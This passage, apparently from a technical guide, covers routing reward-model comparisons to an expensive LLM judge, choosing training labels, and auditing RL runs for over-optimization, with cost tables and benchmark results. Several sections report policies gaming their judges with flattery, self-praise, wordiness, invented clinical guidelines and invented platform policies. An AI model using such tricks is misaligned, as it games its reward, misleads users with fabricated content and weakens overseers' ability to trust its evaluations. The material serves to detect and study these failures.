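If only one feature mattered and the training data held n similar pairs with predictions near 50%, φᵀCφ would be about 4/n. The uncertainty u would be 1.02 with 1,000 similar pairs, 1.18 with 100 and 2.24 with 10. A close call between two familiar kinds of response therefore gets a low u, and the cheap reward model decides it. Xu and colleagues intend this, because they expect a judge to add little where the uncertainty is aleatoric.

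If u is above a chosen threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. It considers six criteria, such as correctness and safety, and returns one of three labels: the first response is better, the second is better, or they are tied. In the policy experiments, a program turns these labels into differences of +2, −2 and 0. A difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. The advantage of response i in a group of K is then its average difference from the others:

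Aᵢ = Σ dᵢⱼ / (K − 1), summed over the other responses j

Suppose the reward model predicts that a response beats three others by 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. Its advantage is the average, 0.6. If the last comparison goes to the judge and the judge prefers the other response, the 0.3 becomes −2 and the advantage falls to −0.17. One verdict can outweigh several of the reward model's predictions, even if the judge only slightly preferred the other response.

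Xu and colleagues first tested the router on two benchmarks of response pairs. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Seconds, uncertain | Seconds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 | 107 | 107 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 245 | 208 |
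| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 540 | 361 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 609 | 541 |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 1,113 | 1,113 |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 | 518 | 518 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 1,113 | 1,093 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 2,200 | 1,979 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 3,007 | 2,615 |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 | 5,642 | 5,642 |

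On RM-Bench, random routing closed 27% of the accuracy gap between the reward model and the judge with 26.7% of the judge calls, about the proportional gain expected. Uncertainty routing closed 43% with the same number of calls. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, presumably because they are harder, but uncertainty routing still did better than random routing when both were given the same amount of time. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs gave about the same accuracy as sending it a random 42.5%, in less than half the time.

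Routing can score higher than the judge alone. On RewardBench's chat questions, the cheap model scored 95.8% and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, scored 95.5%, while the router scored 98.3% at the highest of these partial call rates.

### Policies trained with the router

The policy results are much less decisive. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 prompts with four responses each, which makes six pairs per prompt. The table shows the resulting policies' win rates on two benchmarks and their average score out of 10 on a third, MT-Bench.

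| Reward | Pairs sent to judge | Arena-Hard, % | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 24.5 | 22.31 | 7.47 |
| Cheap model only | 0% | 28.1 | 25.40 | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs to judge | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.28 | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs to judge | 9.0% | 28.9 | 26.34 | 7.63 |
| Uncertain pairs to judge | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.45 | 7.71 |
| Random pairs to judge | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.70 | 7.71 |
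| Random pairs to judge | 9.3% | 27.7 | 25.14 | 7.41 |
| Random pairs to judge | 17.5% | 28.5 | 25.98 | 7.45 |

Uncertainty routing beat random routing at every call rate on the first two benchmarks. This is mildly encouraging, but the largest gain over the cheap model alone on Arena-Hard was 1.7 points, and the confidence intervals there extend about 2 points in each direction. On MT-Bench, random routing did better at the lowest call rate. Two of the policies trained with random routing also did worse on Arena-Hard than the policy that never used the judge. This could be chance, or mixing graded differences with fixed values of ±2 may do some harm.

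The experiment has no policy trained on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts for every pair, so it can't show how much of the judge's benefit the router kept. Training one would have taken 116,736 calls to the judge, or just under ten hours at the provider's limit of 200 a minute. Training lasted only 76 batches of 1,024 responses, which is too short to show whether routing delays over-optimization.

In the invented run, the method would save less than you might expect from its call rates. Sending 18.3% of the run's 1,792,000 pairs to a judge that applies the whole rubric in one call would cost about $2,300 at $0.007 a call. The cheap model would add about $360 because it reads every pair in both orders. Having the judge grade each response once instead would cost $3,584. Routing pairs uses fewer judge calls than grading every response only if the share of pairs sent to the judge is below 2/(n − 1), where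 n is the group size. That threshold is 29% for groups of eight and 13% for groups of 16.

A fixed threshold also makes the total cost of judge calls hard to predict. As the policy moves away from the cheap model's training data, more pairs will exceed the threshold and go to the judge. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during the run to stay within the provider's request limit. A developer with a fixed budget could instead send the most uncertain 10% of pairs at each step.

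### Choosing training labels

Xu and colleagues used each verdict once and did not retrain the reward model on it, though they mention retraining as a natural extension. The pairs worth routing to the judge may not also be good training data.

Ye and Benton compared three ways of choosing examples from a pool of about 100 responses for a cheap grader that they updated by changing its prompt. The first chose responses at random. The second had the cheap grader score each response ten times and chose those with the largest spread relative to their average score. The third chose responses whose advantages differed most between the cheap grader and the expensive judge, which required the judge to grade the whole pool.

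None of the rules improved the correlation between the grader's advantages and the judge's, either at the start of training or after the policy had changed. Two prompts written from the same examples differed more from each other than the rules did on average.

These results are compatible with the benefits of routing. A router replaces the cheap model's prediction with the judge's, which improves accuracy whenever the judge is more accurate on the chosen pairs. Five or ten examples in a prompt, however, have to improve the grading of everything else, and the prompt's wording may matter more than the examples. The two measures of uncertainty also differ, because the spread of repeated gradings includes random noise, while the estimate by Xu and colleagues is designed to measure unfamiliarity.

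Fine-tuning can use more examples than a prompt can. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter policy write four responses to each of 16,800 prompts. GPT graded a small selection of the responses, and a model trained on those grades scored the rest. They used the best and worst responses to each prompt as training pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

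The selection rule picks a varied set of candidates. It represents each candidate as a point in the model's internal space and chooses a set that minimises the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest selected neighbour. With 1,700 gradings, random selection improved the policy by 1.18 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.00 on the knowledge test MMLU. The better of two versions of the variety rule improved it by 1.33 and 1.26. The standard deviations were mostly around half a point, so the advantage over random selection is uncertain.

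Training a grader brought the larger benefit. A grader trained on about 1,500 gradings labelled more than nine times as many pairs. Training the policy on those labels improved both scores by over a point, while training it directly on the purchased gradings improved them by less than 0.1. But more gradings did not always help. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 was smaller with 4,800 gradings than with 1,700, even though the grader's validation accuracy was higher.

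Researchers also disagree about which pairs are most useful for training a reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties, because their outcome is hardest to predict. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found better results with pairs that had a large expected gap in quality. They collected responses to each prompt from a pool of 30 models, estimated each response's quality and uncertainty, and had a judge label one pair per prompt. They then trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the labels from each way of choosing pairs. The table gives the improvement over the untrained model in percentage points, using RewardBench 2 for the reward model and an average of four benchmarks for the policy.

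| Pair sent to the judge | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +27.8 | +4.6 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +29.7 | +1.6 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | +22.4 | +2.3 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +33.9 | +12.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 2 points for reward models and 0.8 for policies as noise. By that standard, selecting responses by uncertainty tied with random selection for reward models and did worse for policies. They suggest that comparing responses that clearly differ in quality gives a less noisy training signal than comparing two strong ones. Their uncertainty estimate might also have contributed to the result, because it measures the spread of separate scores for each response, which under Bradley–Terry training can include shifts that don't affect how responses compare.

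The poor result for pairs of strong responses does not necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, because RewardBench 2 measures general accuracy, not how long a reward model withstands optimization. Quality gaps are also easier to find among responses from 30 different models than among eight responses from one policy.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on the policy's own responses, again with DPO. Its rule chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. The rule gave no consistent improvement over random selection with any of several judges, and each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long. It helped mainly when training was unstable. On a harmlessness task with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, random selection lowered general ability by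 10 to 12 points on average because some runs collapsed, while the rule kept it nearly unchanged.

None of these experiments refreshed a scalar reward model during GRPO, so random selection remains the safer choice for the 5,000 labels in the hypothetical refresh. Perhaps a small additional batch of high-scoring or unfamiliar responses could be included.

### Other mixtures of cheap and expensive graders

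Some systems vary the amount of reasoning behind a verdict instead of which model gives it. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a judge that reasons at length only if several answers generated in parallel fail to converge. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) trains a router to choose between two modes of judging, taking into account how much computation each uses. Training gives extra weight to the cases where the router did worst or used the most computation, so that it should still work if the mix of cases changes, as it would during reinforcement learning.

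*JURY-RL* (2026) reduces calls by sending a formal proof checker only the most common answer among the policy's responses to each question. With 128 questions per step, early steps took about 300 seconds, about 200 of them for checking, compared with 180 seconds for a run that used a language-model judge. Reusing stored results shortens later steps. The method needs answers that can match exactly, so it would not work for medical advice or stories.

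A better cheap grader could make selection unnecessary. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical, legal and financial rubrics with up to 12 different judges. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best judge in each setting. Grading 1,000 responses to medical prompts cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. At those prices, grading all 512,000 responses in the invented run would cost about $230 with Gemma and $68,200 with Opus.

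Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results of policies trained with it, and they trained no policy with Opus, so their comparison doesn't rule out that Opus would have helped. Choosing a cheap judge before seeing such results is also risky. On difficult medical prompts, Qwen3-8B agreed with the reference judges about as well as Gemma did, yet the policy trained with it was worse than before training.

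## Auditing the run with the judge

The distilled model's average score usually rises during a run whether or not the responses improve, because training pushes it up directly. Audits with the judge measure response quality separately.

### One audit, step by step

Before the run starts, the developer chooses 100 prompts that neither the policy nor the distilled model will train on. In the invented run, these can come from the 150 test prompts. The judge has already graded eight of the original policy's responses to each of them, so the starting score requires no further grading.

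Every 50 steps, the training program saves a checkpoint, and the policy writes one response to each audit prompt. The distilled model and the judge both score the 100 responses. The judge's 800 calls cost $5.60 and take about 20 seconds with 512 running at once. Training can continue during the audit.

The developer then compares the judge's average with its averages from earlier audits, and with the distilled model's scores for the same responses. If the judge's average is still rising, the run continues. If it has levelled off while the distilled model's average keeps rising, the distilled model needs a refresh. If it has clearly fallen, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before the fall and refreshes the distilled model before resuming training.

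Rescoring the old audit responses after each refresh keeps the distilled model's averages comparable across audits. Rescoring all 2,000 responses from 20 audits would cost $0.20.

The rubric, the judge's version and the length limit all have to stay the same from one audit to the next. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts with several different judges. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.322 on HealthBench with a limit of 8,192 tokens, but only 0.208 on a sample of the same benchmark with a limit of 1,024. The untrained model scored 0.257 and 0.266 in the same two tests. Training had made the responses much longer, so the policy looked better than the untrained model under the higher limit and worse under the lower one.

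### Warning signs

The clearest warning is a distilled score that rises while the judge's score falls. *Rubric Dropout* reports this pattern, although its cheap grader was an ordinary small judge rather than a distilled one. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the same responses to medical prompts from outside the training data. Both scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science prompts, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

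A fixed bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, because it would shift every audit by the same amount. Claude's errors might still have grown as the policy changed, so the researchers also looked at individual criteria and at the responses themselves. When GPT-4o-mini disagreed with Claude, it was almost always more lenient. Late in the run, responses to the science prompts were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every response reached the length limit.

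Saturated scores are another warning, because they leave little room to distinguish better responses from worse ones. In the medical run, the average training reward between steps 400 and 600 was 98% of the maximum, and the policy's responses became less varied over the same steps.

Length and repetition are useful because a program can measure them for all 512 responses at every step without calling the judge. In one of the story-writing runs by Ye and Benton, the judge's score dropped sharply at step 700, when responses became extremely long and began switching between languages. Growing length can also be a sign of unnecessary text. In one experiment by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge increased the average response length from 1,610 to 3,869 characters and raised the score from 0.266 to 0.296. With a length penalty, the average was 1,815 characters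 and the score was 0.314.

A program can find repeated phrasing by counting how many responses contain each five-word phrase and comparing the counts with those from the original policy. In the medical example, the counts would show the closing claim spreading from one response in 1,000 to nine in ten. This method would miss a trick whose wording changes each time. Wang and colleagues, who added known flaws to a judge, list flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the tricks seen in rubric-based training. They also built an automated system that looks for such tricks in training responses.

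### How large a drop counts

Suppose the judge grades from 0 to 100, and its grades for the policy's responses have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of 100 grades then has a standard error of

15 / √100 = 1.5 points

which is the typical amount by which the average would vary between samples of this size. If two audits use different prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. A common rule ignores differences smaller than two standard errors, which here means about 4.2 points.

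Reusing the same prompts lowers this threshold, because a hard prompt gets low scores in both audits and its difficulty cancels out. If the two scores for each prompt have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 15² × (1 − ρ) / 100)

With ρ = 0.5, this is 1.5 points and the threshold is 3 points. Audits with different prompts would need 200 responses each for the same threshold.

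An audit with a 3-point threshold would detect a real drop of exactly 3 points only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured drop as to enlarge it. The real drop has to be about 4.3 points for an audit to detect it four times out of five. Lowering the threshold to 1 point would take 900 responses and cost $50.40 per audit.

Grading the same responses repeatedly makes an audit only slightly more precise. The noise in the judge's grades was 4 to 5 points in Ye and Benton's story-writing task, and removing all of it would lower an audit's standard error only from 1.5 to about 1.4 points. Most of the variation comes from differences between responses, so extra money is better spent on grading more responses.

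Regrading old responses is still a good way to check whether the provider has changed the judge. If an unchanged judge regrades 100 responses from an earlier audit, the old and new average grades should differ only because of noise. With a noise level of 4.5 points, a shift of more than about 1.3 points would suggest that the judge has changed. Providers do make such changes. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, stopped returning the token probabilities that Liu, Harrington and colleagues needed, so they had to use a newer version in some later runs.

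### Delays and false alarms

With an audit every 50 steps, a sudden failure goes unseen for 25 steps on average. A slow decline takes longer to find because it first has to exceed the threshold. If the judge's score falls by 2 points every 50 steps, the real drop reaches 3 points after 75 steps, and the next audit may come up to 50 steps later. The run would typically get worse for about 100 steps, and repeating them would cost about $139 in hardware.

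A developer who compared each audit only with the previous one might miss this decline, because each drop would be about 2 points. Comparing with the best earlier audit avoids this problem but introduces a bias, since the highest of several noisy averages is probably above its true value. If ten audits all had the same true average, the highest would be about 1.6 points above it. The developer could instead compare the average of the last three audits with the average of the three before, which lowers the threshold to about 1.7 points but lengthens the delay.

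Ye and Benton found over-optimization difficult to reverse, so when they trained against prompted graders, they checked for it by grading 100 responses every 50 steps. The invented run has the same schedule but larger steps. In their story-writing task, the judge graded 100 of every 3,200 responses, compared with 100 of every 25,600 here. Matching that rate would require an audit about every six steps and cost about $900 over the invented run.

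Frequent audits matter most when the reward model could fail quickly. If it failed after as few responses as Ye and Benton's scalar model did, it would fail within about 25 steps of the invented run, and audits every 50 steps could miss the whole decline. A cheaper compromise is to audit every 10 steps for the first 50 steps of the run and the first 50 after each refresh. With three refreshes, this adds 16 audits and costs about $90 more.

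More checks also bring more false alarms. If the policy's quality stays constant, chance will produce a drop of more than two standard errors in about 2.3% of comparisons. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the probability of at least one such drop in 20 is about 37%. Raising the threshold to three standard errors, or 4.5 points, reduces that probability to under 3% but makes the audit slower to detect real declines.

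Keeping the lower threshold and checking each alarm is probably better. The developer can sample another 100 responses from both the current checkpoint and the earlier one, and act only if the drop in the new samples also exceeds the threshold. This costs $11.20 per alarm and reduces the chance of a false alarm during the run to about 1%.

Ye and Benton set the threshold for a refresh at a drop of one standard deviation, but they don't specify whether this is the standard deviation of individual grades or of the average. With the figures above, using individual grades would require a 15-point drop. Using the average would give a false alarm in about 16% of checks, which may be acceptable if a false alarm only causes an early refresh.

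Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that could fill the time between audits without any judge calls. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write each response with and without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [ log p(response given prompt) − log p(response given prompt and rubric) ]

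The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric as it would with it. In each of their four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of when a panel of strong judges gave its highest score. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or very close to it, so it didn't help in deciding when to stop. Measuring the gap once takes 3,000 responses, about as many as six steps of the invented run. The measurement also assumes that the rubric is sound. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

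### Measuring agreement during the run

A fall in advantage correlation shows that the distilled model is getting worse at ranking current responses, so it can give warning before the judge's score falls. But the ordinary audit cannot measure this correlation because it has only one response per prompt.

Ye and Benton's estimate that a clean measurement takes about 1,000 gradings comes from repeatedly resampling both the prompts and the responses to each prompt. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the true correlation is 0.5, the correlation measured from one group of eight responses has a standard error of about

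(1 − 0.5²) / √7 = 0.28

Averaging over 12 prompts, or 96 responses, reduces this to 0.08. Two such measurements would have to differ by about 0.23 to exceed two standard errors. With 125 prompts, or 1,000 responses, a difference of 0.07 would be enough. The real uncertainty is larger, because some prompts are harder to grade than others.

Measuring the correlation in all 20 audits would cost $1,120. The invented run can avoid this expense because the judge already grades 1,000 test responses at each refresh, eight for each of 125 prompts. Those grades show how far the old version's agreement with the judge has fallen and how much of that loss the new version recovers.

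### Blind spots the audit shares with the labels

If the same judge labels the training data and audits the run, the audit can reveal where the distilled model fails to copy the judge, but not where the judge itself is wrong. In the medical example, an invented guideline raised the judge's score by 0.10 and lowered people's rating by 0.20. If training made the policy add an invented guideline to 60% of its answers and changed nothing else, the judge's average would rise by 0.06 while people's average would fall by 0.12. The audit would show a statistically clear improvement, and a larger sample would make that improvement look more certain.

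Liu, Harrington and colleagues found a similar effect in real policies. They used GPT-4o-mini to grade policies trained with different judges, then regraded the same responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer. The table gives the policies' HealthBench scores as percentages.

| Judge used in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
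| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |

GPT-4o-mini scored the policy trained with GPT-4o and the one trained with DeepSeek almost equally, but GLM scored them 4.7 points apart. The scores of the two policies trained with GPT judges fell the most when a model from a different family graded them, which suggests that these policies had partly learned preferences specific to GPT models. Auditing with a larger model from the same family as the training judge may therefore give too favourable a result.

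### Adding a second judge

A second judge from another family is the cheapest remedy, since it can grade the same 100 responses. Judges often differ in strictness. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of their panel on the same medical responses. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 83% and Qwen3-30B on 62%. Almost all of Qwen3-30B's errors were lenient. It wrongly accepted 37% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 1%. Comparing each judge's trend over the run is therefore more informative for an audit than comparing the judges' average scores.

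The choice of judge also affects the policy. In the main comparison by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, policies trained with five different judges scored between 29.6% and 33.9% on HealthBench, compared with 25.7% before training. The best policy improved about twice as much as the worst, with the same rubrics and training method. The researchers seem to have trained only one policy per judge for this test, so some of the spread could come from differences between training runs.

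They also tried using two judges for the reward. A policy trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's grades scored 30.7%, between the scores of the policies trained with either judge alone. Removing responses from the update when the two grades differed by more than 30% of the scale raised this to 34.7%. The best combination used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to the more confident judge, and removed responses on which the two disagreed. Its policy scored 36.4%, compared with 33.9% for the best policy trained with a single judge, and also ranked first when GLM did the grading.

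These gains are promising but may be partly luck. On a sample of HealthBench, the policy trained with Gemini and DeepSeek scored 31.4% when the method removed no responses, 27.3% when it removed 2%, and 33.0% when it removed 5%. Removing so few responses seems unlikely to cause such different effects, so the results may vary considerably between training runs. On science questions, where the researchers repeated training five times, the best combination's advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

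In an audit, disagreements between judges are most useful as a list of responses to read. In four later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek, the judges disagreed strongly on about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher grade in 99.6% of those cases. One question asked whether doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that doctors should not override her, but the policy's response argued that doing so could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. A developer who read a few such cases would quickly see that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring explicit requirements.

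Two judges can still make the same mistake. The invented platform policies that Liu and colleagues found in their experiments with reasoning students deceived both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, but both are OpenAI models, so this does not show that a judge from another developer would also have been deceived. Mahmoud and colleagues used judges from three developers, and each agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts in comparable studies agree with one another. They still do not rule out errors shared by all three.

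### Better information and human review

A judge with more information can correct errors that come from missing knowledge. In the medical example, a judge that could search a database of clinical guidelines would probably find that the cited guideline does not exist. More reasoning without that database might make the judge more suspicious, but it would not establish whether the guideline exists. The reference judge that accepted invented platform policies was already using its highest reasoning setting.

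Detecting faults in the rubric requires a different test, in which the judge compares current responses with the original policy's responses without seeing the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such judges preferred the original model overall in all four of their main runs. Even in the best case, a science run with a strong training judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons. One hundred comparisons in both orders would cost under $2 at the invented run's prices, so this test is worth adding to every audit. Judges without a rubric have their own biases, so after a poor result the developer should read the responses before changing the reward.

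Human review costs more per response than the other remedies, but it can reveal tricks that no one thought to put in a rubric. A small sample is enough to find a widespread habit. If 10% of responses contain a noticeable flaw, a person who reads 20 random responses has an 88% chance of seeing at least one. If only 1% contain it, the chance is 18%. Rare flaws are more likely to appear among the responses the distilled model scores highest, so it makes sense to read some of those too.

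Reviewers should see each current response beside the original policy's response to the same prompt, without the scores or any indication of which is newer. At six minutes per prompt and $100 an hour, a review of 20 prompts costs $200. Medical answers would need a clinician, who might cost more. People can have blind spots too. In Ziegler's summarization runs, the labellers seemed to reward copied sentences.

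Whichever remedy reveals an error, the developer has to correct the judge or its rubric before the next refresh.

### The full cost of the invented run

The table adds the cost of the audits to the costs of labelling, training, refreshing and scoring. It leaves out the cost of the hardware for training the policy, which the run needs with either kind of reward.

| Expense | One judge call per criterion | One judge call per response |
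|---|---|---|
| Labels for 10,000 responses before the run | $560 | $70 |
| Labels for 15,000 responses in three refreshes | $840 | $105 |
| 20 audits of 100 responses | $112 | $14 |
| First training and three retrainings | $500 | $500 |
| Scoring 512,000 responses | $51 | $51 |
| **Total with the distilled model** | **$2,063** | **$740** |
| Judging every response instead | $28,672 | $3,584 |

The judge grades 27,000 responses in all, equal to 5.3% of the number the policy writes during the run. Distillation cuts the cost of judging by about 93% with separate calls and 79% with one call per response. In the one-call case, training the distilled model accounts for two thirds of the total cost, so using fewer labels would save little.

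These totals include only the original judge's audits. They would rise to about $2,775 and $1,354 if a second judge at the same price graded every audit response and a person reviewed 20 prompts at each of the three refreshes.

A cheap judge could cost less than either. The best pair of judges that Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested cost $4.46 for 6,400 responses, with each judge giving one rating and no explanation. At that price, grading all 512,000 responses in the invented run would cost about $357, and there would be no distilled model to train or refresh. The run would still need audits, because its policy could learn to exploit those judges too.
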